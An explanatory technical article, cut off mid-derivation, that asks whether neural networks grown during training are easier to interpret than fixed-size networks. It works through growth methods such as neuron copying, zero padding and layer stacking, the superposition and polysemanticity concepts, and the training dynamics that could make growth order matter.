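# Testing whether grown neural networks are more interpretable than fixed-size networks of equal capacity

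## What the question is, and the concepts it needs

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small units called neurons. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers inside it, so nobody knows beforehand what any particular neuron will do. Most networks have the same neurons throughout training, but some start small and gain neurons or whole layers during training. It is an open question whether a network that grew to a given size is easier to understand, harder to understand, or no different from one that had that size from the start and performs just as well.

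### Neurons, training and growth

A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the products and a constant (the *bias*), and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. A common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Neurons are arranged in *layers*. The first layer receives the raw input, such as pixel values, each later layer receives the outputs of the layer before it, and the last produces the answer. All layers except the last are called *hidden* layers.

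The *loss* is a single number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on the training examples. *Gradient descent* is the usual way to reduce it. For each weight, it works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. An ordinary loss does not reward the network for having neurons whose function a person could describe.

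In a *fixed-size network*, the designer sets the number of neurons before training. *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks* (Jin and Li, 2026) points out that every neuron then stays for the life of the network, whether or not it is used. A *grown network* gains new neurons or layers in one or more *growth steps*. A growth step is *function-preserving* if it leaves the network's outputs unchanged at the moment of insertion. For example, copying a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies preserves the function because the two halved signals add up to the original. Adding a little noise to one copy then lets gradient descent make the two copies differ. *Growth order* is the sequence and timing in which capacity is added. Two networks can have the same final architecture but different growth orders, and a fixed-size network is the limiting case in which all the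 capacity is there from the start.

### Cascade-correlation, an early grown network

The idea is old. Fahlman and Lebiere (1990), in *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture*, wanted faster training, and they blamed part of the slowness on what they called the moving target problem: all the hidden units change at once, so the problem facing each of them keeps shifting. One symptom is a herd effect. If subtask A produces more error than subtask B, many units drift towards A together. Once they have solved A several times over, only B's error remains, the whole herd turns to B, and A comes undone. Fahlman and Lebiere's remedy was to let only one hidden unit learn at a time:

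1. Connect the inputs directly to the outputs, with no hidden units, and train those weights until the error stops falling.
2. If too much error remains, wire up a candidate unit that reads all the inputs and all existing hidden units, but does not yet feed the outputs.
3. Adjust the candidate's incoming weights so that its activity rises and falls with the remaining error as closely as possible.
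4. Install the candidate, freeze its incoming weights for good, and retrain the weights into the outputs.
5. Go back to step 2 until the error is small enough.

The quantity that step 3 maximises is

S = Σₒ | Σₚ (Vₚ − V̄)(Eₚ,ₒ − Ēₒ) |

where Vₚ is the candidate's value on training example p, Eₚ,ₒ is the error left at output o on that example, and the bars mark averages over all examples. The absolute value means that moving exactly against the error counts as much as moving with it, since the output weight can take either sign. In practice the algorithm trains a small pool of candidates side by side and installs the best.

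Freezing makes each unit a permanent feature detector that later units can build on but not change. Fahlman and Lebiere tested this on a benchmark of 194 points lying on two intertwined spirals. All 100 runs succeeded, using between 12 and 19 hidden units. For one 12-unit network, they drew what each unit detects. The first six units follow the first one and a half turns of the spirals, each wrapping slightly further round than the last. After that the pattern breaks down, and the later units each fit part of the remaining error. The order in which the units were added is therefore visible in that finished network, at least to someone who already knows that order.

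This is suggestive, but it does not show that growth makes networks easier to interpret. Fahlman and Lebiere compared the overall output of their network with that of an ordinary one and found the two similar, though theirs was somewhat smoother. They did not compare the individual units. They also note that a permanent unit can serve two outputs at once, by correlating positively with the error at one and negatively with the error at the other.

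### What there is to read

*Legibility* here means how easily a person or a tool can correctly identify what the parts of a network do. Measuring it requires five concepts.

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples "is written in French" and "mentions a dog". A network would be easiest to read if it had one neuron per feature, but real networks mostly do not. A *monosemantic* neuron responds to one feature, while a *polysemantic* neuron responds to several unrelated features. The announcement of *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and one in a vision model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.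 Whether a neuron is monosemantic depends partly on how features are defined. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) points out that a neuron that responds to cats and dogs is monosemantic if the feature is "mammal" and polysemantic if the features are species.

In *superposition*, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features stored in a single number. The number is 1 if only the first feature is present, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if neither is. A ReLU can read both back correctly unless they occur together, in which case they cancel and both seem absent. If each feature independently occurs in 5% of inputs, that happens in one input in 400 on average. Sharing a dimension therefore causes few errors when features are rare, and *Toy Models of Superposition*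 (2022) showed that small trained networks do share dimensions. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) calls the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself its *feature capacity*, which is one half for each of the two features above.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as another example from Shi and colleagues shows. Suppose two neurons each respond to one feature. Rotating the representation by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the two feature directions stay at right angles. In principle, then, growth could make neurons less polysemantic without changing the amount of superposition, or the reverse. In practice, how interpretable a network appears also depends a good deal on whether researchers inspect neurons or features. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*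 describes decomposing a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, which a human evaluator working blind rated far more interpretable than the neurons.

A *module* is a group of neurons with strong connections to each other and weak connections to the rest. In the trained agents of *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), one group handles movement along the x axis and another handles movement along the y axis. People hope modularity will help with interpretation because a researcher can study one such group at a time. But *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) distinguishes modules that work on their own from specialists that have adapted to and still depend on each other, and these interdependent specialists would be much less useful for interpretation.

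A *circuit* is the subset of neurons and connections that carries out one task. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes circuit analysis as the search for components that are causally responsible for a behaviour. Correlation with the behaviour is not enough. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025), Kong, Subramanian and colleagues trained networks to detect whether all four inputs in at least one group are on. A single neuron can form a circuit that does this for one group. If the inputs are 0 or 1, the four weights are 1 and the bias is −3.5, the sum is positive only when all four inputs are on, so the ReLU passes a signal only then. This circuit is very clear, but it would be less clear if the same neuron also had to detect a second group.

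### The question, stated exactly

Fix a final architecture A and a level of loss L. Train many networks that grow to A and reach L, and many that have A from the first step and reach L, varying the random seed within each group. Choose a legibility measure M. The question is whether

Δ = (average M of the grown networks) − (average M of the fixed-size networks)

differs from zero by more than the variation between seeds would explain. Since M can measure polysemanticity, modularity or circuit clarity, there are at least three such questions, and they need not have the same answer. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) is a good warning on this point. It concerns a different change to training, one that encourages neighbouring neurons to behave alike, with the architecture held constant. At the weaker setting, accuracy was practically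 unchanged (61.4% against 61.2%) and so was the average monosemanticity score of the neurons (0.235 against 0.234). The circuits nonetheless became more concentrated.

The condition on loss is needed because networks of equal size can perform differently. In *Growing Transformers* (2025), a nine-layer language model built up in stages, with its earlier layers frozen, ended with a training perplexity of 4.12, against 3.71 for a model of the same depth trained all at once. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) If the weaker model were more interpretable, that could be because it had learned less. But networks that perform equally well can still differ internally. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) notes that networks with quite different sensitivities to shape and texture can classify images equally well. Without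 such differences, matching loss would leave little for growth order to affect.

Two related questions are easier to answer. The first is whether growing a network saves compute. It often does, because part of the training runs on a smaller network. On the two-spirals problem, Fahlman and Lebiere counted about 19 million basic operations for an average run, against 438 million for the fastest fixed-size method they knew of. An online survey chapter, also titled *Growing Transformers*, cites a 54.6% speed-up in training a model with seven billion parameters. But a network that takes less compute to train can be just as hard to interpret as one that takes more.

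The other question is whether bigger networks are more legible. It is more likely to cause confusion, because every grown network is bigger than it used to be. Kong and colleagues split the neurons of small networks partway through training, keeping the number of non-zero weights constant. On a task with eight groups of four inputs, total feature capacity rose from 3.9 in the unsplit networks to 7.0 in the split ones. Splitting at random, without using the groups, raised it almost as much, to 6.8. A wider layer has more dimensions to divide among features, so some of that rise would probably have appeared in a network that was wide from the beginning. Comparing a grown network with a smaller one therefore cannot separate the effect of growth from the effect of size.

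As of December 2026, searches have turned up no study that measures modularity, polysemanticity and circuit clarity on grown and fixed-size networks matched in both size and loss. Partial comparisons tend to have either the right baseline or the right measurements. *Neurogenesis Deep Learning* (2016) compared a grown network with a control of identical size, but only on how well they reconstructed images. Jin and Li ran ordinary networks at both the final and the peak size of their own, and their main results are accuracy and compute. In *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity*, Lillo and Cheney (2026) retrained the final architectures of their grown networks from scratch, which is very nearly the baseline the question calls for, but used it to compare accuracy. Kong and colleagues measured feature capacity, how well the weights cluster into the true groups, and how many connections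 serve more than one group. Their control was the narrower unsplit network, which in their worked example scored 78.7% against 99.4% for the best split one, so neither width nor performance was equal. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) studies depth-grown transformers by reading out answers early, swapping blocks of layers and disabling late ones, which tests how the layers divide up the work more than what any neuron represents. A full comparison could still exist under another name, since several research communities study growing networks and use different terms.

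## How new neurons are added, and what each method leaves in the weights

"Growth" covers several quite different procedures. *GradMax* (Evci, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes growth methods by when they add neurons, where they add them, and what weights they start them with. Traces of those starting weights can survive to the end of training, so a legibility measure might reflect how the new neurons were initialized instead of the order in which they were added.

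### Copying a neuron and splitting its output

Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2016), in *Net2Net*, widened trained networks by copying neurons that were already there. Take a hidden unit with one incoming weight of 2, one outgoing weight of 3 and no bias. For an input of 1, its value is 2 and it adds 2 × 3 = 6 to the output. Copying it takes two steps:

1. Create a second unit with the same incoming weight, 2.
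2. Divide the outgoing weight by the number of copies, so that each copy has 1.5.

Each copy now adds 2 × 1.5 = 3, and the total is still 6. For an input of −1, the ReLU gives zero before and after. The function is unchanged for every input, but the network now has two identical units.

To widen a whole layer, Chen and colleagues pick the units to copy at random, and can pick the same one repeatedly. If new unit j is a copy of old unit g(j), and n(g(j)) units now share that origin, its outgoing weight is

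v′(j) = v(g(j)) / n(g(j))

With three copies in the example, each would have an outgoing weight of 1. The number of copies per neuron therefore varies in the widened layer, and some neurons have no copy.

*The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the alternatives to an even split. The outgoing weights can be any numbers that add up to 3, such as 1 and 2. With ReLUs, one can also split the incoming weight and copy the outgoing one, so two units with incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 3 again add 3 + 3 = 6. These networks give the same output for every input, but an algorithm that looks for modules using the sizes of the weights would start from different numbers in each.

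Chen and colleagues add depth in a similar way. They insert a layer in which each neuron has a weight of 1 from the neuron directly below it and 0 from all the others. Values that have already passed through a ReLU are never negative, so they pass through this layer unchanged. At this point the wiring is very simple, but the layer does not change what the network computes.

The widening experiment started with an image classifier that had about 30% of the usual weights in most of its layers. After widening, it reached the same accuracy as a standard-sized network trained from random weights, and did so sooner. We can't tell from this result whether the copied neurons ended up doing different jobs.

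### Why identical copies stay identical

Suppose that, for an input of 1, the loss rises by one unit for each unit of increase in the output. Call this rate the error signal. Suppose also that each weight moves by 0.1 times its gradient. For each of the two copies:

- The gradient of the outgoing weight is the error signal times the unit's value, 1 × 2 = 2, so the weight falls from 1.5 to 1.3.
- The gradient of the incoming weight is the error signal times the outgoing weight times the input, 1 × 1.5 × 1 = 1.5, so the weight falls from 2 to 1.85.

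The copies still have identical weights after the step, so every later step will also treat them alike. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) derive this for whole layers in *SPARKLING* and call it a "symmetry lock". A network in this state has more neurons than before but can compute only what the narrow network could. Changing the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) does not necessarily help. Yu and colleagues show that the lock also holds under Muon, an optimizer designed to make the updates within a weight matrix less alike.

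There are several ways to break the tie:

- Add noise to one copy. With incoming weights of 2 and 2.01, the pair adds 6.015 instead of 6, so the step preserves the function only approximately. Using 1.99 and 2.01 brings the total back to exactly 6 as long as both units are active.
- Train with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step. The two copies are then off at different times and drift apart. Chen and colleagues consider extra noise unnecessary in that case.
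- Split the outgoing weight unevenly. Sareen and colleagues prove that the gradient of each copy's incoming weight is the original gradient times that copy's share of the outgoing weight. With outgoing weights of 1 and 2, the incoming gradients are 1 and 2, and one step moves the incoming weights to 1.9 and 1.8.
- Reset the optimizer's memory for the new copy only. Many optimizers step along a running average of past gradients. Say that average is 1.0, the next gradient is 1.5, and the average keeps nine tenths of its old value. The old unit's average becomes 1.05, while the reset unit's becomes 0.15. Resetting both copies, or giving both the old average, leaves the tie in place.

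The uneven split probably has a weaker effect in practice than the arithmetic suggests. Adam, a very common optimizer, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, which largely cancels a constant difference in scale, such as one gradient being twice another.

### What happened when researchers broke the tie

Yu and colleagues compared these remedies on a language model with 2.5 billion parameters, of which about 0.5 billion are active at a time. They trained it on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), doubled the inner width of its expert sub-networks by copying, and trained it on another 100 billion. Their full method resets the optimizer's memory for the new weights and briefly raises the learning rate (the step size) for those weights alone.

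| Treatment | Final loss |
|---|---|
| Never widened | 2.3673 |
| Copies, tie left alone | 2.3276 |
| Copies with equal and opposite noise | 2.3256 |
| Copies with a random uneven split | 2.3234 |
| Copies with a 1:2 split | 2.3180 |
| Copies with the full method | 2.3153 |
| Full width from the start | 2.3096 |

The ranking fits the symmetry lock, since every method of breaking the tie between copies did better than plain copying. The plain-copying result in the second row is harder to explain. Copies that stayed identical could compute nothing new, yet plain copying closed about two thirds of the gap between the narrow model and the one that was wide throughout. Rounding errors may have pushed many pairs apart, or the doubled weights may have made the same function easier to train. The losses alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so anyone measuring the interpretability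 of such a network would have to check directly how similar the copies still are.

Plain copying also did poorly while the tie remained. It ended at 2.3276, clearly worse than starting the new units' incoming weights at random values (2.3177) or at zero (2.3157). When Yu and colleagues applied their full method to both copies and zero starts, the two finished almost level, at 2.3153 and 2.3154. Preserving the network's function at the moment of growth therefore does not guarantee that the new neurons will be used well.

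Matching grown and fixed-size networks is also complicated because loss and benchmark scores can rank them differently. The model grown with the full method had a slightly higher loss than the one that was wide from the start, but a higher average score on the benchmark tasks (60.30 against 59.64). Yu and colleagues suggest that grown models end up in a different region of weight space, though benchmark scores are very indirect evidence of that.

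In *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth*, Unlu (2026) tested how much the answer depends on the training that follows. Unlu took a language model with 8.5 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, and doubled its width in several ways. One method added exact copies of existing neurons. Another placed the old network in one half of the new one and started the other half dormant. Unlu scored each method by its average loss over the training steps after growth.

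Exact copies won all six 16-step comparisons. Over 128 steps, copies won all three comparisons in which training was randomized by shuffled data and dropout, while the dormant half won all three with a fixed data order and no dropout. Two of the dormant half's wins were tiny, less than 0.005 in average loss per step, and the third was about 0.03.

Unlu tentatively suggests that randomness lets the copies diverge, and that they can't do so without it. The experiment changed shuffling and dropout together, so it can't separate their effects. But shuffling alone can't make exact copies differ, because both receive the examples in the same order. If Unlu is right, dropout must have caused the divergence. The experiment used one dataset, two seeds and 128 steps, so it gives only weak evidence about early training and doesn't show what the finished neurons would look like.

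Unlu's "escape" score could be useful well beyond that experiment. It is the share of an update that takes the network away from what the narrow network could do:

E = ‖Δ − Π(Δ)‖² / ‖Δ‖²

Here Δ is the update, and Π replaces the updates of a set of copies with their average. In the even split, both incoming weights moved by −0.15, so the average equals each update and E is 0. In the 1:2 split, they moved by −0.1 and −0.2. Each differs from the average by 0.05, which gives E = 0.005 / 0.05, or 10%, for the incoming weights. If E stayed near zero throughout training, that would mean the copies never separated. A high E shows only that they moved apart, and they could well have become two neurons that are equally hard to interpret.

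### Adding a fresh neuron

Giving a new neuron random incoming weights and an outgoing weight of zero preserves the network's function exactly without copying an existing neuron, because the new neuron adds nothing to the output.

Suppose the incoming weight is 0.7 and the outgoing weight is 0, with the same input, error signal and step size as before. The outgoing gradient is 1 × 0.7 = 0.7, so the outgoing weight moves to −0.07. The incoming gradient is 1 × 0 × 1 = 0, so the incoming weight doesn't change. From the second step on, the incoming weight changes too, but slowly at first, because its gradient is multiplied by an outgoing weight of only −0.07. The neuron starts out responding to something arbitrary, and can keep doing so for a while because these gradients are weak.

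Setting both weights to zero is much worse. The gradient for the outgoing weight is then zero because the neuron's value is zero, and the gradient for the incoming weight is zero because the outgoing weight is zero. Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, show that ordinary gradient descent can leave such neurons permanently idle. They enlarged a language model from 32 million to 286 million parameters by padding its weights with zeros. The final loss was 2.76 without noise and 2.46 with noise of a suitable size. The width went from 256 to 1,280, so four fifths of it was new, and much of that new width may have stayed unused in the run without noise.

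Their preferred recipe does not preserve the function. It multiplies all the inherited weights by 0.4, pads with zeros and then adds noise everywhere. In the running example, the old unit's weights fall from 2 and 3 to 0.8 and 1.2, and before the noise it adds 0.96 to the output instead of 6. In their tests on language models with up to 610 million parameters, this recipe consistently beat copying in the style of Chen and colleagues. They argue that large inherited weights keep the new neurons from having much effect. With shrinking, the weights moved further from their starting values, and the attention weights they tracked used more independent directions. So growth can also leave a trace in the sizes of the weights, with larger weights in old neurons than in new ones. The strength of this trace depends on a setting that has nothing to do with growth order.

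Sareen and colleagues describe a more misleading kind of unused neuron. Two new neurons are given the same incoming weights, but outgoing weights of +1 and −1. Both respond to the input, perhaps to a recognisable feature, but their contributions to the output cancel. A researcher who looked only at what activates them could mistake them for meaningful detectors.

### Choosing new neurons by their gradients

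Evci and colleagues wanted new neurons to learn quickly from their first step. They set the incoming weights to zero instead of the outgoing ones, and pointed the outgoing weights in the direction that makes the first gradient as large as possible.

Their method builds a table M from a batch of training examples. It has one row for each unit in the layer above the new neuron and one column for each unit in the layer below. Each entry is the average of the error signal at the upper unit times the value of the lower unit. A large entry means that a connection between those two units would change the loss quickly. If W holds the new neurons' outgoing weights, the gradient of their incoming weights is WᵀM, and the problem is to

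maximise ‖WᵀM‖² subject to ‖W‖ ≤ c

where c limits the size of the weights. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds the strongest directions in M and gives the solution directly.

Suppose M has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first new neuron feeds only the first upper unit, and its first training step connects it to the first lower unit. If the method adds a second neuron at the same time, that one links the second pair. Each neuron has a single job only because the example has a separate error in each row. In a real network, the strongest direction will usually mix many units, since the method selects for large gradients and not for separate features. Neurons added together still start with outgoing weights at right angles to one another, whatever they later represent.

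A new neuron's input is exactly zero, where the ReLU has a corner and software often treats its slope as zero. A zero slope would keep the neuron from learning, so Evci and colleagues set the slope at that point to 1.

They tested the method by training "student" networks to imitate a "teacher" network. One student grew from 5 to 10 hidden units, the same number as its teacher, and another grew from 25 to 50. In both cases, using gradients to set the new neurons' initial weights gave a lower training loss than setting them randomly. The larger student matched a network that had 50 units throughout training, but in the smaller test no growth method matched the fixed-size network. The initial weights of new neurons can therefore change the final loss even when the growth schedule and final size are the same. A legibility study that used only one initialization method could not attribute its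 result to growth in general.

### Stacking new layers on frozen ones

All the methods so far let the old neurons go on learning. *Growing Transformers* does not. It builds a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, three blocks at a time:

1. Train the first three blocks together with the final layer that predicts the next token.
2. Freeze those blocks.
3. Put three new blocks on top, and train only these and the final layer.
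4. Freeze and repeat until there are nine blocks.

Unlike copying, this changes the network's function. In the logged results, perplexity jumped from 4.21 to 7.53 around one such addition and was back to 4.18 at the next reading. In the first version of *Net2Net*, Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015) criticised earlier methods of this kind for such temporary setbacks. They also objected that frozen parts cannot adapt to the new ones.

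The second objection fits the perplexity gap mentioned earlier, 4.12 for the stacked model against 3.71 for the baseline trained all at once. Both models used the same fixed table for turning tokens into numbers. The stacked model also had higher perplexity with a simpler fixed table (4.16 against 3.72) and with a learned one (4.04 against 3.77). After the spike, the stacked model improved only slightly on its earlier 4.21, while the baseline fell from 4.04 to 3.71 over the same period. Each result comes from a single run without separate tuning, but chance alone is unlikely to explain three gaps of this size.

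Growth order, the freezing of old blocks, or both could explain this disadvantage. The stacked model had only 105.0 million trainable weights at a time, compared with 180.5 million for the baseline, and it could not update its early layers once they were frozen. Separating the two effects would require a third model that adds blocks on the same schedule but keeps training the old ones.

Freezing leaves the network with groups of blocks trained at different times. Blocks one to three were trained to predict the next token before the later blocks existed, so a researcher who reads predictions from the third block should find unusually good ones. They are good because the third block was once the top of the network, though they might look like evidence of a clear division of labour.

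### Traces that can distort a legibility measure

Duplicate neurons can make a network look more or less interpretable than it is. If a layer has one monosemantic and one polysemantic neuron, copying the monosemantic one twice raises the monosemantic share from half to three quarters without changing what the network computes. But it also makes circuits larger, because three neurons now do the job of one. Switching off a single neuron also has a smaller effect. In the example with two copies, removing one reduces the output from 6 to 3, whereas removing the original would have reduced it to 0.

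Before measuring anything, a researcher could merge exact duplicate neurons by adding up their outgoing weights, and delete idle ones, without changing the network's function. But the cleaned network would be smaller than the fixed-size one it was supposed to match, and merging near-duplicates would change the function. It seems safest to report results both with and without this clean-up.

The table sets out the main traces. Methods that copy whole transformer layers leave their duplicates in different layers instead of side by side.

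| Growth method | What is inherited | What is frozen | Structural trace | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying with an even split, tie unbroken | All old features; new neurons repeat them | Nothing | Exact duplicates | Clarity, if the copied neurons are monosemantic; clutter, if circuits look larger |
| Copying with noise, an uneven split or a reset | All old features; new neurons start from them | Nothing | Families of similar neurons | Clarity: a family passes for a module |
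| Inserting a layer that passes values through | All old features | Nothing | One-to-one wiring | Clarity: sparse connections in a layer that may do little |
| Fresh neuron with zero outgoing weights | Old neurons keep their weights; new ones start at random | Nothing | Weak neurons with partly random inputs | Clutter: neurons with no obvious function |
| Padding with zeros only | Old neurons keep their weights; new ones start empty | Nothing by design, but new weights get no gradient | Idle neurons | Clarity: fewer neurons look polysemantic, and circuits look small relative to the network |
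| Neurons chosen by gradient | Old neurons keep their weights; new ones target the remaining error | Nothing | Outgoing weights that start at right angles | Clarity: right angles pass for an absence of superposition |
| New layers on frozen ones | All old layers, unchanged | All earlier layers | Age layers | Clarity: the boundary between two training stages passes for a boundary between modules |

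## Why growth order might or might not change what neurons represent

Growth order could affect what a grown network's neurons represent even if the network has no duplicates, idle neurons or other leftovers from its starting weights. This would happen if the features it learned while small ended up arranged differently than they would have been in a network that started at full size. Theory gives reasons to expect either outcome, and most of the reasoning can be followed in a very small model.

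### A toy model of superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* squeezes n features into m hidden units and then tries to read them back:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the vector of feature values, Wx is the vector of hidden unit values, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Each column wᵢ of W is the direction of one feature, and each row corresponds to one hidden unit. The loss is the squared difference between x and x̂, and it can weight features differently.

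The capacity of feature i is

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where the sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Two features of equal length pointing in opposite directions have 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 each. Three spread evenly around a circle have 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3 each. The capacities can't add up to more than m. As Shi and colleagues point out, capacity is purely geometric, so it doesn't tell us how accurately a feature can be read back or whether the network uses it.

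Features share dimensions more when they are rarer. With five features of varying importance and two hidden units, the toy model gave each of the two most important features its own dimension when features were common, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon, each with a capacity of about 2/5.

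### Why order could matter

A small network has room for only a few features, so it should learn the most useful ones first and leave the rest to neurons that arrive later. Scherlis and colleagues make the first half of this precise for a related model with squared activations. The best allocation gives each feature

Cᵢ = (k − 1)/(k − 3) · vᵢ/λ − 2/(k − 3)

with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1. Here vᵢ is the feature's importance, and k is its kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher for a feature that is usually near zero and occasionally large. The number λ is whatever makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions.

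For three features with importances 3, 2 and 1 and a kurtosis of 5, the formula becomes 2vᵢ/λ − 1. With one dimension, λ is 10/3 and the capacities are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. With two dimensions, λ is 2 and the capacities are 1, 1 and 0. So a network that grows from one dimension to two should start with the first two features sharing a dimension and end with each in its own.

But the best allocation for two dimensions is the same however the network reached two dimensions. Growth order can therefore have a lasting effect only if several solutions are equally good or gradient descent fails to reach the best one. *Toy Models of Superposition* found such failures when it varied how rare one of five features was. Gradient descent had trouble moving between the pentagon and the two opposite pairs, and often stopped at the worse arrangement. In larger toy models, though, features sometimes jumped from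 one capacity to another during training, so early arrangements aren't always permanent.

A small start could also keep a network from finding some features in the first place. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, studied sparse parity, where each of D inputs is +1 or −1 and the answer is the product of k of them. Once those k inputs are known, a network needs only about k neurons, whatever D is. Finding them is much harder, because a narrow network's gradients contain very little information about which inputs matter. For one class of starting weights, Singh and colleagues derive the trade-off

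N × R ≈ D^(k−1)

up to constants and logarithms, where N is the number of fresh training samples and R is the *effective width*, which counts how many really different responses the neurons have. For D = 100 and k = 3 the product is 10,000, so an effective width of 10 would need about 1,000 samples and an effective width of 100 about 100.

This comes from an idealised model of two-layer training, but it suggests that a grown network would learn hard-to-find features late, if at all. It also suggests that copying neurons wouldn't help until the copies start to differ, because exact copies don't increase the network's effective width.

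### Fixed-size networks also learn in stages

Fixed-size networks often don't use all their capacity from the start, although the argument for an order effect assumes they do. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) shows that wide networks trained from small initial weights can behave as though neurons were being added to them.

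A *saddle point* is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but some direction still leads downhill. Training slows to a crawl near one, and the loss stays flat for a while before it drops. In saddle-to-saddle dynamics this happens repeatedly:

1. The network starts near the saddle where all weights are zero.
2. It leaves along a path on which it computes only what a one-unit network could compute.
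3. It approaches the best one-unit solution, which is another saddle for the wider network.
4. It leaves that saddle along a path that uses two effective units, and so on until the loss is low enough.

Two theorems underlie this picture. First, if a narrow network is at a point where its gradient is zero, a wider network has matching points where it computes the same function and its gradient is also zero. One can build such a point by copying a unit and dividing its output between the copies, or by adding a unit whose weights are all zero. Second, units with equal weights stay equal during training (the symmetry lock), and units with zero weights stay at zero.

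These constructions are also growth steps. Training a narrow network until it stops improving and then adding zero-weight units puts it at a kind of saddle that a fixed-size network may reach on its own. If both networks leave the saddle in the same direction, growth order has made no difference to what their neurons represent.

In one type of network, the units separate because weights that start larger grow faster. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a weight v that grows at a rate of v². If two such weights start at 0.02 and 0.01, the second has reached only about 0.0196 when the first reaches 1. Random differences at the start therefore determine the order in which the weights become large.

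In ReLU networks, many neurons may instead line up in the same direction and act as one unit, so what grows is the number of these groups. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) derives a similar collapse to a few directions when training is noisy. A fixed-size network can therefore end up with near-duplicate neurons too, so finding them in a grown network doesn't prove that growth caused them.

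*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) proves that a fixed-size ReLU network can learn one neuron at a time. The proof covers two-layer networks whose training inputs are at right angles to one another, in the limit of very small starting weights. Training proceeds in jumps, each of which takes a single neuron from zero to its final value, where it stays for the rest of training. This closely resembles cascade-correlation, except that all the neurons are present from the start and none are frozen. In a test with six neurons and 64 data points, the loss dropped at the times the theory predicted.

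Learning in this order does not make the neurons easy to interpret, though. In Town and colleagues' setting, a new neuron fits every remaining data point that has the right sign and falls on its active side. The neuron's random starting weights determine its active side, which contains about half of all points on average. If 32 of the 64 points have positive labels, the first neuron to fit positive points would fit about 16 of them. Apart from their label, those points would have in common only that they happened to fall on the same side.

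*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) gives another reason to doubt that the number of neurons available early on matters much. It studies the XOR problem, where the answer is "yes" if exactly one of two inputs is on. Under an assumption about how the features align, any sufficiently large network trained from small weights ends up with the same features as a network with four neurons.

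All of this depends heavily on the starting weights. Zhang and colleagues found that larger random starting weights shorten the plateaus, and that networks generally don't pass from saddle to saddle if those weights are large enough. In some architectures, extra width also shortens the plateaus, because the largest starting values lie closer together. Networks with tanh activations probably don't follow the saddle-to-saddle pattern in general. A grown network might therefore differ from a fixed-size network with large starting weights and match one with small starting weights, so an experiment should include both kinds of fixed-size network.

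The theory is also much weaker for deep networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) analyses only the escape from the first saddle and offers its account of the later stages as a conjecture. It finds that the best escape route uses nearly a single direction in the later layers, though the first few layers can use more. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) also describes the full sequence in deeper networks as an open problem.

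### Crowding that outlasts its cause

Suppose a small network has already crowded two features into one dimension. Whether extra capacity separates them depends on how strongly the loss pushes them apart, which we can calculate in the toy model.

Let each feature be active with probability p, independently of the other, and let its value be uniform between 0 and 1 when it is active. There is one hidden unit, with W = [s, −s] and b fixed at 0, so each feature has a capacity of 1/2. If only one feature is active, s = 1 reconstructs it perfectly. If both are active, the hidden unit encodes only their difference. The network outputs 0 for the smaller feature and too small a value for the larger one, and with s = 1 both errors equal the smaller value. Minimising the loss compensates by raising s² slightly above 1, to (8 − 5p)/(8 − 6p), or about 1 + p/8 when p is small.

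Add a second hidden unit with weights u₁ and u₂. Before the ReLU, output i changes by

uᵢ(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂)

Every term contains a product of two new weights, so a unit that starts at exactly zero stays idle, as with zero padding. If the weights are tiny, the change in average loss has two parts:

- Inputs with both features active contribute −p²[(u₁² + u₂²)/4 + u₁u₂/3]. This uses two averages for a pair of uniform numbers: their product averages 1/4, and the square of the smaller one averages 1/6.
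- Inputs with one feature active contribute +p²(u₁² + u₂²)/12, because s² is already slightly too high for them and the new weights push the output higher still.

To leading order in p, the sum is

−(p²/6)(u₁ + u₂)²

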